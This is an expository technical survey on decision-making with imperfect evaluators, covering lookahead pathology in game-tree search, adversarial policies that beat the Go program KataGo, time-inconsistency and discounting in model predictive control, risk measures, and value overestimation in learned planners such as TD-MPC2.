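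Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior estimate. Suppose options are typically worth 0.5, with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.1. One option scores 0.6 with a typical error (σ) of 0.05, and another scores 0.7 with a typical error of 0.3. The shrinkage factor that Oren and colleagues use, τ² / (τ² + σ²), is 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Multiplying each score's distance from 0.5 by its factor gives corrected estimates of 0.58 and 0.52, so the first option now ranks higher. If every option had the same typical error, the correction would lower the winner's score without changing which option wins. Ben-Haim notes that the difficulty is knowing the probabilities. A typical value network outputs one number for a position, without an error bar.

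### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

Nau (1980) described an infinite class of game trees in which deeper minimax search makes the choice of move more and more random. Until about that time, nearly everyone working on game programs had assumed that deeper search would choose better moves. The effect is now called lookahead pathology. According to Zuckerman and colleagues (2018), Dana Nau and Don Beal discovered it independently.

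A one-move search can amplify the evaluator's errors. Suppose a game has two moves in every position and no draws, with wins and losses scattered at random among the final positions. The evaluator misjudges 10% of positions, independently of each other. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that the opponent can win. A one-move search recognizes the loss only if the evaluator judges both of those positions correctly, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The error rate for lost positions therefore rises from 10% to 19%.

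The error rate for won positions falls to 7% at this level, but the higher error rate for lost positions raises it one level up. If 38.2% of positions at every level are lost for the player to move, the share that keeps this game balanced, a two-move search misjudges about 14% of each kind. A ten-move search misjudges 25% of lost positions and 48% of won ones.

One objection is that real evaluators get more accurate near the end of a game. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) tested this on a game Judea Pearl invented for studying search algorithms. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains. If that square is a one, the player who moved last wins. Nau's evaluator counted the ones on the board, a sensible guide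 that becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks.

With seven or fewer moves left, deeper search tended to help. In longer games, it made the choice worse increasingly often, until the search came within one move of the end. For deeper search to help, the evaluator therefore has to improve with depth faster than minimax compounds its errors.

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) brings together three decades of explanations for search pathology, in which searching deeper leads to worse decisions. It finds the pathology most pronounced when each position has many moves, when nearby positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluator can output only a few different scores.

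Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether UCT has the same problem as minimax. In their artificial games, every position is won for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate.

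Their theorem covers a critical rate of 1, so that only one move is ever good enough. UCT with a search budget of N nodes will then exhibit lookahead pathology whenever its exploration constant satisfies

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

even if the evaluator is perfect. This is an enormous constant. For position values between 0 and 1, it comes to about 330 for a budget of 100 nodes and 233,000 for 10,000 nodes, while practical programs use constants of around 1. At such settings the exploration bonus swamps the values, and UCT fills in the tree level by level.

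A tree with two moves per position shows why UCT can fail even with perfect scores. The correct first move leads to a winning position and the wrong one to a losing position. Over the next three levels, the shares of winning positions after the correct and wrong moves are 100% and 50%, 50% and 25%, and 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves at every level, so by the tenth it is 0.2 percentage points. UCT averages all these scores, most of which come from the deepest levels. A search usually stops partway through a level, and the effect of which positions it added last can outweigh such a small gap. Minimax with the same perfect scores would choose correctly at any depth, so the failure here comes from the averaging rather than the evaluator.

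The experiments are more relevant to practice, because Nguyen and Ramanujan found pathology at much smaller constants than the theorem requires. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and compared UCT's accuracy after 10 simulations with its accuracy after up to 100,000. They drew the evaluator's score for each position at random from the scores Stockfish gives to won or lost chess positions. With a critical rate of 1, pathology appeared at every exploration constant and number of moves per position they tried. At 0.9 it appeared mainly with many moves and more exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Alpha-beta search also showed pathology, mostly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. In Pearl's game, UCT showed little or no pathology.

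Critical positions are common in chess. Using Stockfish's deep searches as a stand-in for the truth, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled. Yet deeper search helps chess programs. The usual explanation, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), is that nearby positions in real games depend on each other. For example, a player who is a queen ahead is usually still a queen ahead after the next move. Another possible reason is that some lines of play end early. Nau (1983) reports that such endings, scattered through the tree, remove the pathology, since a search that finds one no longer needs the evaluator there.

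Researchers later found pathology in some real games. Zuckerman and colleagues list two chess endgames, the board game kalah and the sliding-tile 8-puzzle. It is unclear how much of the UCT result applies to AlphaZero's search, where a good prior would keep the search from spreading evenly over bad moves.

### Errors that related positions share

The resemblance between neighboring positions that protects chess from pathology has a cost, because it also gives their scores similar errors, and those do not average out. If each score has a typical error of σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n scores has a typical error of

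σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, averaging 100 scores reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.071, and averaging a million scores still leaves it at 0.071.

The best evidence that this matters comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which combines a policy and value network with Monte Carlo tree search. They trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponents could query its network on any position but had no access to its weights.

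The paper's first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, then passed too, ending the game when the scoring rules favored the opponent. It won 99.9% of games against the network labeled Latest when KataGo played without search. After KataGo's last move in these games, its value network gave KataGo a more than 99.5% chance of winning.

A small amount of search protected KataGo from this opponent. The opponent's strongest version won 88% of games when KataGo used 8 search visits per move and 8% when it used 16, and it could no longer exploit KataGo at 32. Two consecutive passes end the game, so even a tiny search can reach a result that the rules determine.

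Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing prematurely, called the result Latest-def, and trained a second opponent against it. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. Much more search did not cure that:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-def | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
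| Latest-def | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Latest | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Latest | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Latest | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. Still, Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

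The opponent loses to amateur Go players, and on a public server it ranked at about the level of a novice. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

During these games KataGo's value network typically gives it a winning chance of over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. For most of the game its scores therefore agree with each other and are badly wrong, the kind of error that a Bellman check misses. (In some games the estimate swings wildly first, which a check would catch.)

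This probably also explains why extra simulations do so little. If the moves that save the ring and the moves that ignore it all look like near-certain wins, the search can't use their values to tell them apart. The formula for AlphaZero's visit shares then gives back the prior policy, so most of the extra visits go to the moves the network already favored.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly. They took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the opponent and found KataGo's last chance to win in each. KataGo had chosen the wrong move in all ten at 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight at 500,000 visits. The earlier version had trained only against KataGo with small searches. The final version won games against KataGo at 1 million visits. In five positions taken from those games, KataGo still chose a losing move every time after 1 billion visits.

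The final opponent seems to have adapted to deeper search. In 25 games won by the earlier version, it captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 games that the final version won against KataGo at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. Each extra move multiplies the number of lines KataGo has to examine. Training an opponent is also a search over KataGo's errors, and it selects the positions that the evaluator overrates most and the planner is least able to correct.

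### Attempts to remove the shared error

If the weakness lies in the evaluator, the natural fix is to train a better one. KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions in December 2022, and the resulting networks soon learned to beat the original opponent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new opponents against these networks and against two other defenses. One was an arms race, in which KataGo and its opponent took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The best results against each defense, all with KataGo or its replacement searching 65,536 visits per move, were:

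| Defense | Won by a new opponent |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three opponents used variants of the ring attack. Humans see only minor differences between these variants and can defend against any of them about equally well, but a network that had learned to handle one often failed against another. The defenses did make attacks harder. The opponent that beat the arms-race network needed 26% as much training compute as that network, compared with 14% for the original ring attack on KataGo.

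The transformer result rules out one popular explanation, that convolutional networks process groups of stones too locally to recognize a ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that only plays itself may rarely encounter a ring in danger. They have not tested that directly, and they leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

More search weakened some attacks. One new opponent got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games against a December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it did worse at higher visit counts. Another, trained against the arms-race network, won 81% at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096. So a larger search could correct some of the errors that training had left in place, but not others.

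The two cases differ in how far the search has to look before the evaluator stops being wrong. After a premature pass, the rules settle the game within two moves. After a fatal mistake near a ring, the evaluator may misjudge the position for eight moves, and because it is confident, the search avoids the line that would reveal the error. More search helps when it reaches positions that the evaluator judges well, or outcomes fixed by the rules, before the shared error determines the move. A search budget that is large enough for ordinary games can still be too small against an opponent that seeks out positions the evaluator misjudges.

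## Does a controller that replans at every step keep to its plans?

A game program starts a new search after every move, so the line of play it expects can change each time. Robot controllers often replan many times a second. Whether such a controller carries out its plans depends largely on how it values what happens after each plan ends.

### The control loop

Model predictive control usually works with costs instead of rewards, so lower totals are better. Let ℓ(x, u) be the cost of taking action u in state x, and let f(x, u) be the state that follows. At every step, the controller measures the current state x₀ and looks for the N actions that minimize

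ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_(N−1), u_(N−1)) + V(x_N)

while respecting limits such as the maximum force of a motor. N is the horizon, and the terminal cost V stands for everything after it. The controller executes only u₀ before replanning with the same horizon.

The standard design in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2023) also requires the plan to end in a terminal set, a group of states from which a simple backup controller can continue without breaking any limits.

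An example in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) shows why the terminal set matters. A cart moving at 1 meter per second, with maximum braking of 2 meters per second squared, needs 0.25 meters to stop. If it is 0.15 meters from the edge of its safety margin, no plan can preserve the margin, however often the controller replans. A plan that is safe up to its horizon can still end in such a state.

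### News and moving horizons

The wall in Lee's example may move, and the controller forecasts its position from each new measurement. If the wall comes closer than forecast, the controller may brake earlier or back away. Responding to new information like this is the main reason for replanning. It doesn't count against time consistency, which concerns only cases where nothing unexpected happens.

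A plan can also change because the horizon has moved. A ten-step plan made now covers steps 0 to 9, and the next plan covers steps 1 to 10, so adding step 10 can change the plan even if the cart and the wall are exactly where the controller predicted. Engineers can check for new information by comparing each measured state with the previous prediction, which Lee also recommends as a test of the model. If the two match and no forecast has changed, any change in the plan must come from the moving horizon or from an optimizer that stopped too early.

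The moving horizon does no harm if the terminal cost is exact, meaning that it satisfies the Bellman equation for costs:

V(x) = minimum over u of [ℓ(x, u) + V(f(x, u))]

Suppose the controller has found the best N-step plan and executed its first action, reaching x₁. The remaining N − 1 actions must be the best way to finish that plan from x₁, since a better finish would have improved the whole plan. Replanning from x₁ replaces V(x_N) in the objective with the cost of one more step plus V of the state after it. By the Bellman equation, the minimum of this sum over the extra step equals V(x_N) for every x_N. The ranking of the possible ways to continue is therefore unchanged, and the rest of the old plan is still optimal.

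If V is not exact, the two amounts differ by the Bellman error of V at x_N. As before, a constant error does not affect which plan the controller chooses, but an error that varies between end states can make it switch to a plan that ends in a different state.

### Waiting for ever

Müller and Grüne (2016), in *Economic model predictive control without terminal constraints for optimal periodic behavior*, showed that this kind of controller can perform badly even with a perfect model. Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*, give a version of their counterexample with three states, called −1, 0 and 1, and no terminal cost:

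| Move | Cost |
|---|---|
| Stay at −1 | 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 0 | 1.5 |

Once the system leaves −1, it alternates between 0 and 1 forever, at an average cost of 0.75 per step. Staying at −1 costs 1 per step, so a controller that starts there should leave immediately.

With a horizon of 3, leaving at once has a cost of 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5. Waiting one step and then leaving has a cost of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the controller waits. One step later, the system is still at −1, as predicted, and the plan was to leave now. But the controller solves the same three-step problem again, gets the same solution and waits. This repeats at every step, so the controller never leaves. Its total cost over 100 steps is 100, compared with 74.5 for leaving at once.

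A longer horizon does not reliably help:

| Horizon | Leave at once | Wait one step, then leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Leave |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | Wait |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Leave |
| 5 | 4 | 3.5 | Wait |

At every odd horizon from 3 upward, a plan to leave at once ends with the move that costs 1.5. Waiting one step pushes that move just past the horizon, which makes the plan 0.5 cheaper however long it is. (At horizon 1, the two choices tie.)

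The controller's preference between waiting and leaving thus reverses with each extra step of lookahead, although its model is exact and it solves every problem perfectly. At a fixed odd horizon, it follows a fixed rule that would be optimal for an agent that liked being at −1, so someone who saw only its choices could not tell that it was failing to carry out its plans.

The problem also occurs outside toy systems with three states. Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues simulated an oscillator whose best cycle takes six steps. From one starting state, the controller waited forever at horizons of 15, 21, 27 and so on. From nearby states, it got caught in a poor cycle around that state.

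### Putting a price on the end state

Without a terminal cost, the controller treats 0 and 1 as equally good places to end, although the next move costs 0 from 0 and 1.5 from 1. A terminal cost V can correct this. The total cost over an infinite future is infinite here, so V has to measure the excess over the average of 0.75 per step. Solving the Bellman equation with 0.75 subtracted from each step's cost gives V(0) = 0, V(1) = 0.75 and V(−1) = 0.25. With V added at horizon 3, leaving at once costs 2.5 + 0 = 2.5 and waiting one step costs 2 + 0.75 = 2.75, so the controller leaves. It also leaves at horizon 1, where leaving costs 1 and waiting costs 1.25.

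The terminal cost need not be exact to be useful. For the common task of bringing a system to rest at a target, where the cost is zero, the standard condition in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* is that the backup controller's next step from any state in the terminal set satisfies

ℓ(x, u) + V(f(x, u)) ≤ V(x)

V may therefore be too high, but the backup controller must be able to finish the task at a cost of at most V. After each step, the main controller could follow the rest of its old plan and then add one step of the backup controller, without exceeding the old plan's remaining predicted cost. It switches to another plan only if that plan's predicted cost is no higher. Summed over all steps, this means that even if the controller changes plans, its actual total cost never exceeds the predicted cost of its first plan, as long as the model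 is right.

Schwenkel and colleagues point out that this approach requires engineers to know the best long-run behavior in advance and to redo the design whenever the cost function changes.

For a cycle, the constraint may also fix the point where each plan must end. Schwenkel, Briem and colleagues tested this in *On discount functions for economic model predictive control without terminal conditions* (2024), using a system whose best behavior alternates between two states. If the system started on the best cycle but one step out of phase with the constraint, the controller had no feasible plan at horizons below 20. At longer horizons, it had to leave the cycle and rejoin it in the required phase.

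Another design lets the controller choose the cycle on which its plan ends, and adds the cost of one full turn of that cycle to the total. Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2020), in *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control*, show that this can fail too. In a three-state example much like the one above, the controller can wait forever at arbitrarily long horizons with an even number of steps. A full turn has the same cost wherever the plan joins the cycle, so the total still doesn't distinguish between ending just before the low-cost move and just before the high-cost one. Their method stores the cost of each step of the last chosen cycle and uses these costs to constrain the next choice.

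### Commitment and discounting

Müller and Grüne proposed that the controller execute as many actions before replanning as the best cycle has steps, which is two in the waiting example. With a horizon of 3, the controller waits once, moves to 0 and then follows the cycle, so it wastes one step and its average cost is 0.75 from then on. The method requires knowing the length of the best cycle. It also prevents the controller from reacting to new information between plans, and Köhler and colleagues consider it inadequate when the cycle is long.

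Linear discounting, proposed by Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues, needs no such knowledge. The controller multiplies the cost k steps ahead by (N − k)/N, where N is the horizon. With a horizon of 3, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Leaving at once then costs 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, and waiting one step costs 1 + 0.67 + 0 = 1.67. The controller leaves at every horizon of 2 or more.

Their proof that the average cost approaches the best possible value as the horizon grows relies mainly on two assumptions, dissipativity and controllability. Dissipativity means, roughly, that leaving the best cycle always adds cost, after adjusting for costs that have only shifted in time. Controllability means that the system can move between states near the cycle in a limited number of steps while staying near it. The system must also be able to reach the cycle from its starting state.

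Giving later costs less weight is not enough by itself. Schwenkel, Briem and colleagues (2024) describe a discount that gives steps 1 and 2 the same weight, steps 3 and 4 a lower shared weight, and so on. After step 2, waiting and leaving cost the same, because both follow the cycle and each pair of steps costs 1.5 times its shared weight. The comparison therefore depends only on the first three steps, where waiting is cheaper at every horizon. They prove that a large class of discounts does work, if the discount has the same shape at every horizon and falls continuously from 1 to 0.

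Discounting can make the controller need a much longer horizon. In a simple model of economic growth, where the best behavior is a steady state, ordinary model predictive control came within about 10⁻⁹ of the best average cost at a horizon of 9, while linear discounting needed a horizon of 10,000. Discounting only the second half of the horizon can help. In the system that alternates between two states, this version reached the best performance at all horizons from 7 upward, while full linear discounting did so from 11 upward.

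The undiscounted controller does well in the growth model because of the turnpike property, which means that a long optimal plan stays close to the best long-run behavior for all but a fixed number of its steps. *Economic receding horizon control without terminal constraints* (2013) uses this property, together with controllability, to prove near-optimal performance when the best behavior is a steady state.

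The turnpike property is not enough when the best behavior is a cycle. In the waiting example, a 101-step plan spends 99 steps on the best cycle, so the plan is nearly ideal. But one of the other two steps is the wait at the start, which is the only step of the plan that the controller executes. This problem doesn't arise when the best behavior is a steady state, because every step there has the same cost, so there is no higher-cost step to delay past the horizon.

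### Strotz on changing plans

Economists studied the same problem much earlier. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considers a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives each date a weight that depends on how far away it is. He asks whether the person, if free to reconsider, will follow the original plan even when all expectations about future desires and means prove correct. He concludes that the person generally will not.

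The best plan makes the weighted benefit of a little more consumption equal at all dates, so the plan depends on the ratios between the weights. A person will stick to a plan made in 1956 only if, when 1957 arrives, they still give 1958 the same weight relative to 1957. Strotz proves that this holds for all dates only if the weight has the form kᵗ, where t is the distance in time and k is a constant, which means the person discounts the future at a constant rate.

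A moving horizon breaks this rule. It gives weight 1 to the next N steps and weight 0 to everything after them, so each step's weight jumps from 0 to 1 when it enters the horizon. The waiting controller keeps postponing the heavily penalized move to a step that still has weight 0.

Linear discounting also fails Strotz's test. Suppose a controller with a horizon of 3 must incur a cost of either 1 at step 1 or 1.8 at step 2. At step 0, these costs count as 0.67 and 0.60, so it plans to wait. At step 1, they count as 1 and 1.2, so it takes the immediate cost. Yet linear discounting achieves nearly the best average cost in the long run. Schwenkel and colleagues reject constant-rate discounting for their purpose because its weights add up to a finite total, so the long-run savings from reaching the best cycle may be too small to justify the cost of getting there. Keeping to its plans is therefore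 neither necessary nor sufficient for a controller to perform well over time by the original costs.

Strotz describes two ways to deal with the conflict. One is to commit in advance, which a controller does when it executes several actions before replanning. The other is to consider only plans that one will actually follow. In the waiting example at horizon 3, leaving now costs 2.5. Waiting costs 2 if the controller expects to leave at the next step and 3 if it expects to wait again, so it should wait now only if it expects to leave next. The only consistent pattern alternates between waiting and leaving, so the controller would wait at most once.

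Planning of this kind partly defeats the purpose of a short horizon. *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures* (Cohen and Elliott, 2018) points out that to predict tomorrow's decision, the planner must look as far as tomorrow's horizon, a day beyond today's. The same applies to each later day, so the planner might as well use the longer horizon from the start.

### Risk measures

Designers sometimes want a controller to give rare disasters more weight than an average would. They can use a risk measure, which turns an uncertain loss into a single number that emphasizes bad outcomes. A risk measure can make plans inconsistent even when the horizon does not move.

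*A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example that amounts to tossing a coin twice, where the coin's probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. The cost is 100 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match, and the risk is the higher of the two expected costs. After the first toss, however it lands, the probability that the second will differ is at most 0.6, so the risk is 60. Before the first toss, the probability that the two will differ is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 for either coin, so the risk is 48.

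An agent choosing between this gamble and a certain cost of 50 prefers the gamble before the first toss and the certain cost afterwards, whichever side comes up. The toss gives it new information, but it could have predicted the change of mind because both results lead to it. A trader could exploit this. An agent facing the certain cost would pay 1 to swap it for the gamble and then, after the toss, pay 9 to swap back, ending up paying 60 instead of 50.

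A time-consistent risk measure rules this out. If two options cost the same up to some later stage, and the measure will rate one of them as no riskier than the other in every possible state at that stage, it must also do so now. Nested measures have this property. They work backward from the end, replacing the uncertain future at each state with its risk one step ahead:

cost now + ρ(next cost + ρ(cost after that + …))

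Here ρ is a risk measure for a single step. In the coin example, the risk after the first toss is 60 whichever way the coin lands, so the nested risk before the toss is also 60, and the agent prefers the certain cost both before and after it. Chow and Pavone cite a theorem that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form. The ordinary average and the worst case are both time-consistent.

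The nested measure is more pessimistic than the original. It uses a probability of 0.6 for tails after heads and 0.6 for heads after tails, but no single coin can have both. A designer who is sure that the same coin makes both tosses may therefore consider 48 more accurate, even though it leads to inconsistent choices.

Nested measures give consistent judgements about wealth on a fixed date, but not about wealth on a date that keeps moving. Cohen and Elliott note that bank regulators measure market risk over the next ten days and credit risk over the next year, so the date at which they assess the outcome moves forward every day.

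Their example is an investor who looks two periods ahead in a market that lasts three. The investor holds an asset, can sell it at any time and cannot buy it back. In each period, the price makes one of two changes with equal probability:

| Period | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −10 |
| 3 | +100 | −0.1 |

The investor values an uncertain gain Q at −10 · log₁₀(average of e^(−Q/10)), which penalizes large losses heavily. At the start, the investor looks only two periods ahead. Holding through both periods is worth −2.49 and selling after the first is worth 0.19, so the investor plans to sell after the first. One period later, the investor can see the possible gain of 100 and so keeps the asset to the end.

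By the original two-period measure, the investor's value has fallen from 0.19 to −2.49. Over all three periods, however, the final policy is worth 0.47, more than the plan. Cohen and Elliott call such decisions dependable. They prove that if the investor can always stop at the horizon, later changes of plan never lower the policy's value, as measured at the start over the whole period.

This condition explains why changing plans helps the investor but not the waiting controller. The investor can obtain the value of a two-period plan by selling at the horizon and keeping the money. The controller's plans leave out the next cost of 1.5, which it would incur because it cannot stop at state 1.

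## What does planning optimize when the model and the value function are learned?

The waiting controller had a perfect model, and an exact terminal cost would have fixed the problem, but robots rarely have either. Many newer controllers use one network to predict what each action will do and another to score where a plan ends, so errors in both affect which plan looks best.

### Lookahead as a step of Newton's method

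Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, explains why a rough terminal cost is often good enough when the model is exact. His simplest example has a single number x as its state. An action u changes x to a·x + b·u and costs q·x² + r·u². The lowest possible total cost from x is K*·x², where K* solves the Bellman equation, which here reduces to

K = F(K) = q + a²·r·K / (r + b²·K)

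Suppose a = 2 and the other constants are 1, so the state doubles at every step unless the controller acts. K* is then about 4.24. A controller that looks one step ahead with some other coefficient K̃ in its terminal cost has the following real costs:

| Coefficient K̃ in the terminal cost | Error in K̃ | Real cost coefficient | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +89% | 4.38 | 3% |
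| 5 | +18% | 4.25 | 0.3% |
| 3 | −29% | 4.33 | 2% |
| 2 | −53% | 5.00 | 18% |
| 1.1 | −74% | 22.6 | 433% |
| 1 or less | −76% or worse | infinite | |

A terminal cost that is 89% too high still gives a controller whose real cost is only 3% above the minimum. The lookahead chooses a rule u = L·x, whose real cost coefficient solves the linear equation K = q + r·L² + (a + b·L)²·K. On a graph, the right side is a straight line that touches the curve F at K̃ and never goes below it, because F uses the lowest-cost rule for each K. The line is therefore the tangent to F at K̃, and the controller's real cost coefficient is the value of K where this tangent meets the diagonal. Newton's method for solving K = F(K) finds its next guess in the same way. Close to K*, the error left after this step is proportional to the square of the evaluator's error, so halving the evaluator's error cuts the excess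 cost to about a quarter.

The step fails when the tangent is too steep to meet the diagonal at a positive value, which happens here when K̃ is 1 or less. The controller then acts too weakly to shrink the state. In this example, overstating future costs is much safer than understating them, because F flattens out above K*.

Looking further ahead can make up for a bad evaluator, because each extra step applies F once to K̃ before the Newton step. With K̃ = 0.5, one-step lookahead lets the state grow without limit. Two-step lookahead starts the Newton step from F(0.5) = 2.33 instead, and is only 9% worse than optimal. When a controller performs badly, Bertsekas recommends either longer lookahead or a more powerful network. His account extends well beyond this example.

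Only the comparison of first actions acts as the Newton step. Bertsekas therefore argues that a planner should make that comparison exactly and can approximate later steps, and he warns that Monte Carlo tree search often prunes first moves. *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas, 2024) tested this by wrapping a search around existing chess engines. The wrapper tries every legal move, using one engine to predict the opponent's reply and another to score the resulting position. With Stockfish in both roles and perfectly predicted replies, it beat Stockfish 7.5–2.5 at half a second per engine call and drew 5–5 at five seconds.

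This is weak evidence for the theory. The wrapper makes about two engine calls per legal move, or roughly 60 in a typical position, while its opponent had the computing resources of a single call. In the older Stockfish test, eight times as much thinking time gained 218 Elo points, slightly more than a 7.5–2.5 score implies. Gundawar and colleagues reply that such a small increase in search depth cannot explain their results, but they did not run a match with equal total computation.

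### A wrong model with the right behavior

The Newton account assumes that the model is accurate. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a controller can behave optimally even when its model is wrong, if its designers change the costs to compensate. Let V*(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s in the real world, and Q*(s, a) the lowest expected cost after first taking action a. The controller uses V* as its terminal cost and replaces the real cost of each step with

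L̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · average of V*(ŝ)

where ŝ is the next state according to the wrong model.

For example, suppose a robot can turn left or right, each at a cost of 1, with no discounting. Turning left leads to a place from which finishing costs 10, and turning right leads to one from which finishing costs 4, but the robot's model has the two places swapped.

| Turn | Real total | Total with the wrong model and real costs | Altered cost of the turn | Total with the wrong model and altered costs |
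|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 11 | 5 | 11 − 4 = 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Right | 5 | 11 | 5 − 10 = −5 | −5 + 10 = 5 |

With the real costs, the controller turns left, which is the worse choice. With the altered costs, it turns right.

The proof covers plans of any length. When the controller adds up the altered costs along a predicted path, most of the V* terms cancel, leaving Q* for the first action plus the amount by which each later action's Q* exceeds V* at the predicted state. Those later amounts are never negative and are zero for optimal actions. The optimal policy therefore minimizes the total however wrong the predicted states are, as long as V* stays finite along the path the model predicts for that policy.

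A cost function alone therefore doesn't reveal what a controller's behavior achieves. This robot minimizes the real cost, in which left and right turns count the same, when its code uses the altered costs but not when it uses the real ones. Someone who read the altered costs would wrongly conclude that its designers wanted to penalize left turns and reward right ones.

Applying the formula requires knowing Q*, which would make the controller unnecessary. Gros and Zanon instead use reinforcement learning to adjust the controller's cost functions, constraints and model based on its performance on the real system. They warn that fitting the model more closely to data can, alone, make the controller worse.

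### Models that need only predict what matters

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, searches inside a learned model that is trained only to predict rewards, values and move probabilities. The model's internal states don't have to represent the chessboard or the game screen, and they can leave out anything that doesn't help with those predictions.

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) uses a similar model for simulated robots. One network compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called a latent state. Other networks predict the next latent state, the reward, and the total future reward Q after a given action. A further network, the policy prior, proposes actions. Unlike MuZero's model, this one is trained to make each predicted latent state match the one computed from the next real observation, though it is not trained to reconstruct the observation itself.

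At each decision, the planner samples sequences of actions, some of them from the policy prior. It runs each sequence through the model and scores it by

predicted rewards for the first H steps + γ^H · Q at the end

It then samples again around the best-scoring sequences, repeats this several times, and executes only the first action. The usual settings are a horizon of three steps, 512 sequences and six rounds, which require 9,216 model evaluations per decision.

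Because the horizon is so short, the score depends mostly on Q. If the reward is constant and γ is 0.99, the first three steps contribute 3% of the total. Hansen and colleagues nevertheless got strong results using the same settings for all 104 tasks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s.

### The value of a policy that does not act

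TD-MPC2 trains Q toward the reward plus the discounted Q of the next state, and it takes the next action in that target from the policy prior. Q therefore estimates the return from taking an action and then following the prior. When the planner uses Q to score what happens after its three-step horizon, it is in effect looking for the three actions that would be best if the prior chose all the later ones. But the planner chooses every action, and the prior only supplies some of its candidates.

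If Q were accurate, it would usually be too pessimistic about the combined system, since the planner performs better than the prior. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, found that Q is instead too high even for the prior. They compared it with the prior's actual average return over 100 episodes:

| Task | Numbers to choose per action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
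| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, walking over slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

They attribute this to the mismatch between the two policies. The training data contain the planner's actions, but the targets for Q depend on the prior's actions, which may be rare in the data. In their toy example, the evaluator overrates one of two final states. From one starting point, the planner finds a better reward one step ahead and takes it, so it never visits the overrated state and the error remains. From another starting point, the same error leads the planner to the wrong final state. An agent that followed only its value estimates would have gone to the overrated state early, received the lower reward and corrected the estimate.

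A three-step search guarantees little protection against errors in the learned value function. Lin and colleagues show that, compared with acting on the values directly, planning H steps ahead multiplies the effect of value errors in their worst-case bound by at most γ^(H−1), where γ is the discount factor. For H = 3 and γ = 0.99, that factor is about 0.98, a guaranteed reduction of only about 2%.

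Their remedy is to train the prior to choose actions like the planner's, as well as actions with a high Q. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code, and it greatly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks. It more than doubled the average score on a set of humanoid locomotion tasks. On seven dog and humanoid tasks from another benchmark, the average gain was slight and came mainly from the dog tasks. A version whose prior was trained only to imitate the planner did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tried it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the policy that Q evaluates close to the planner's.

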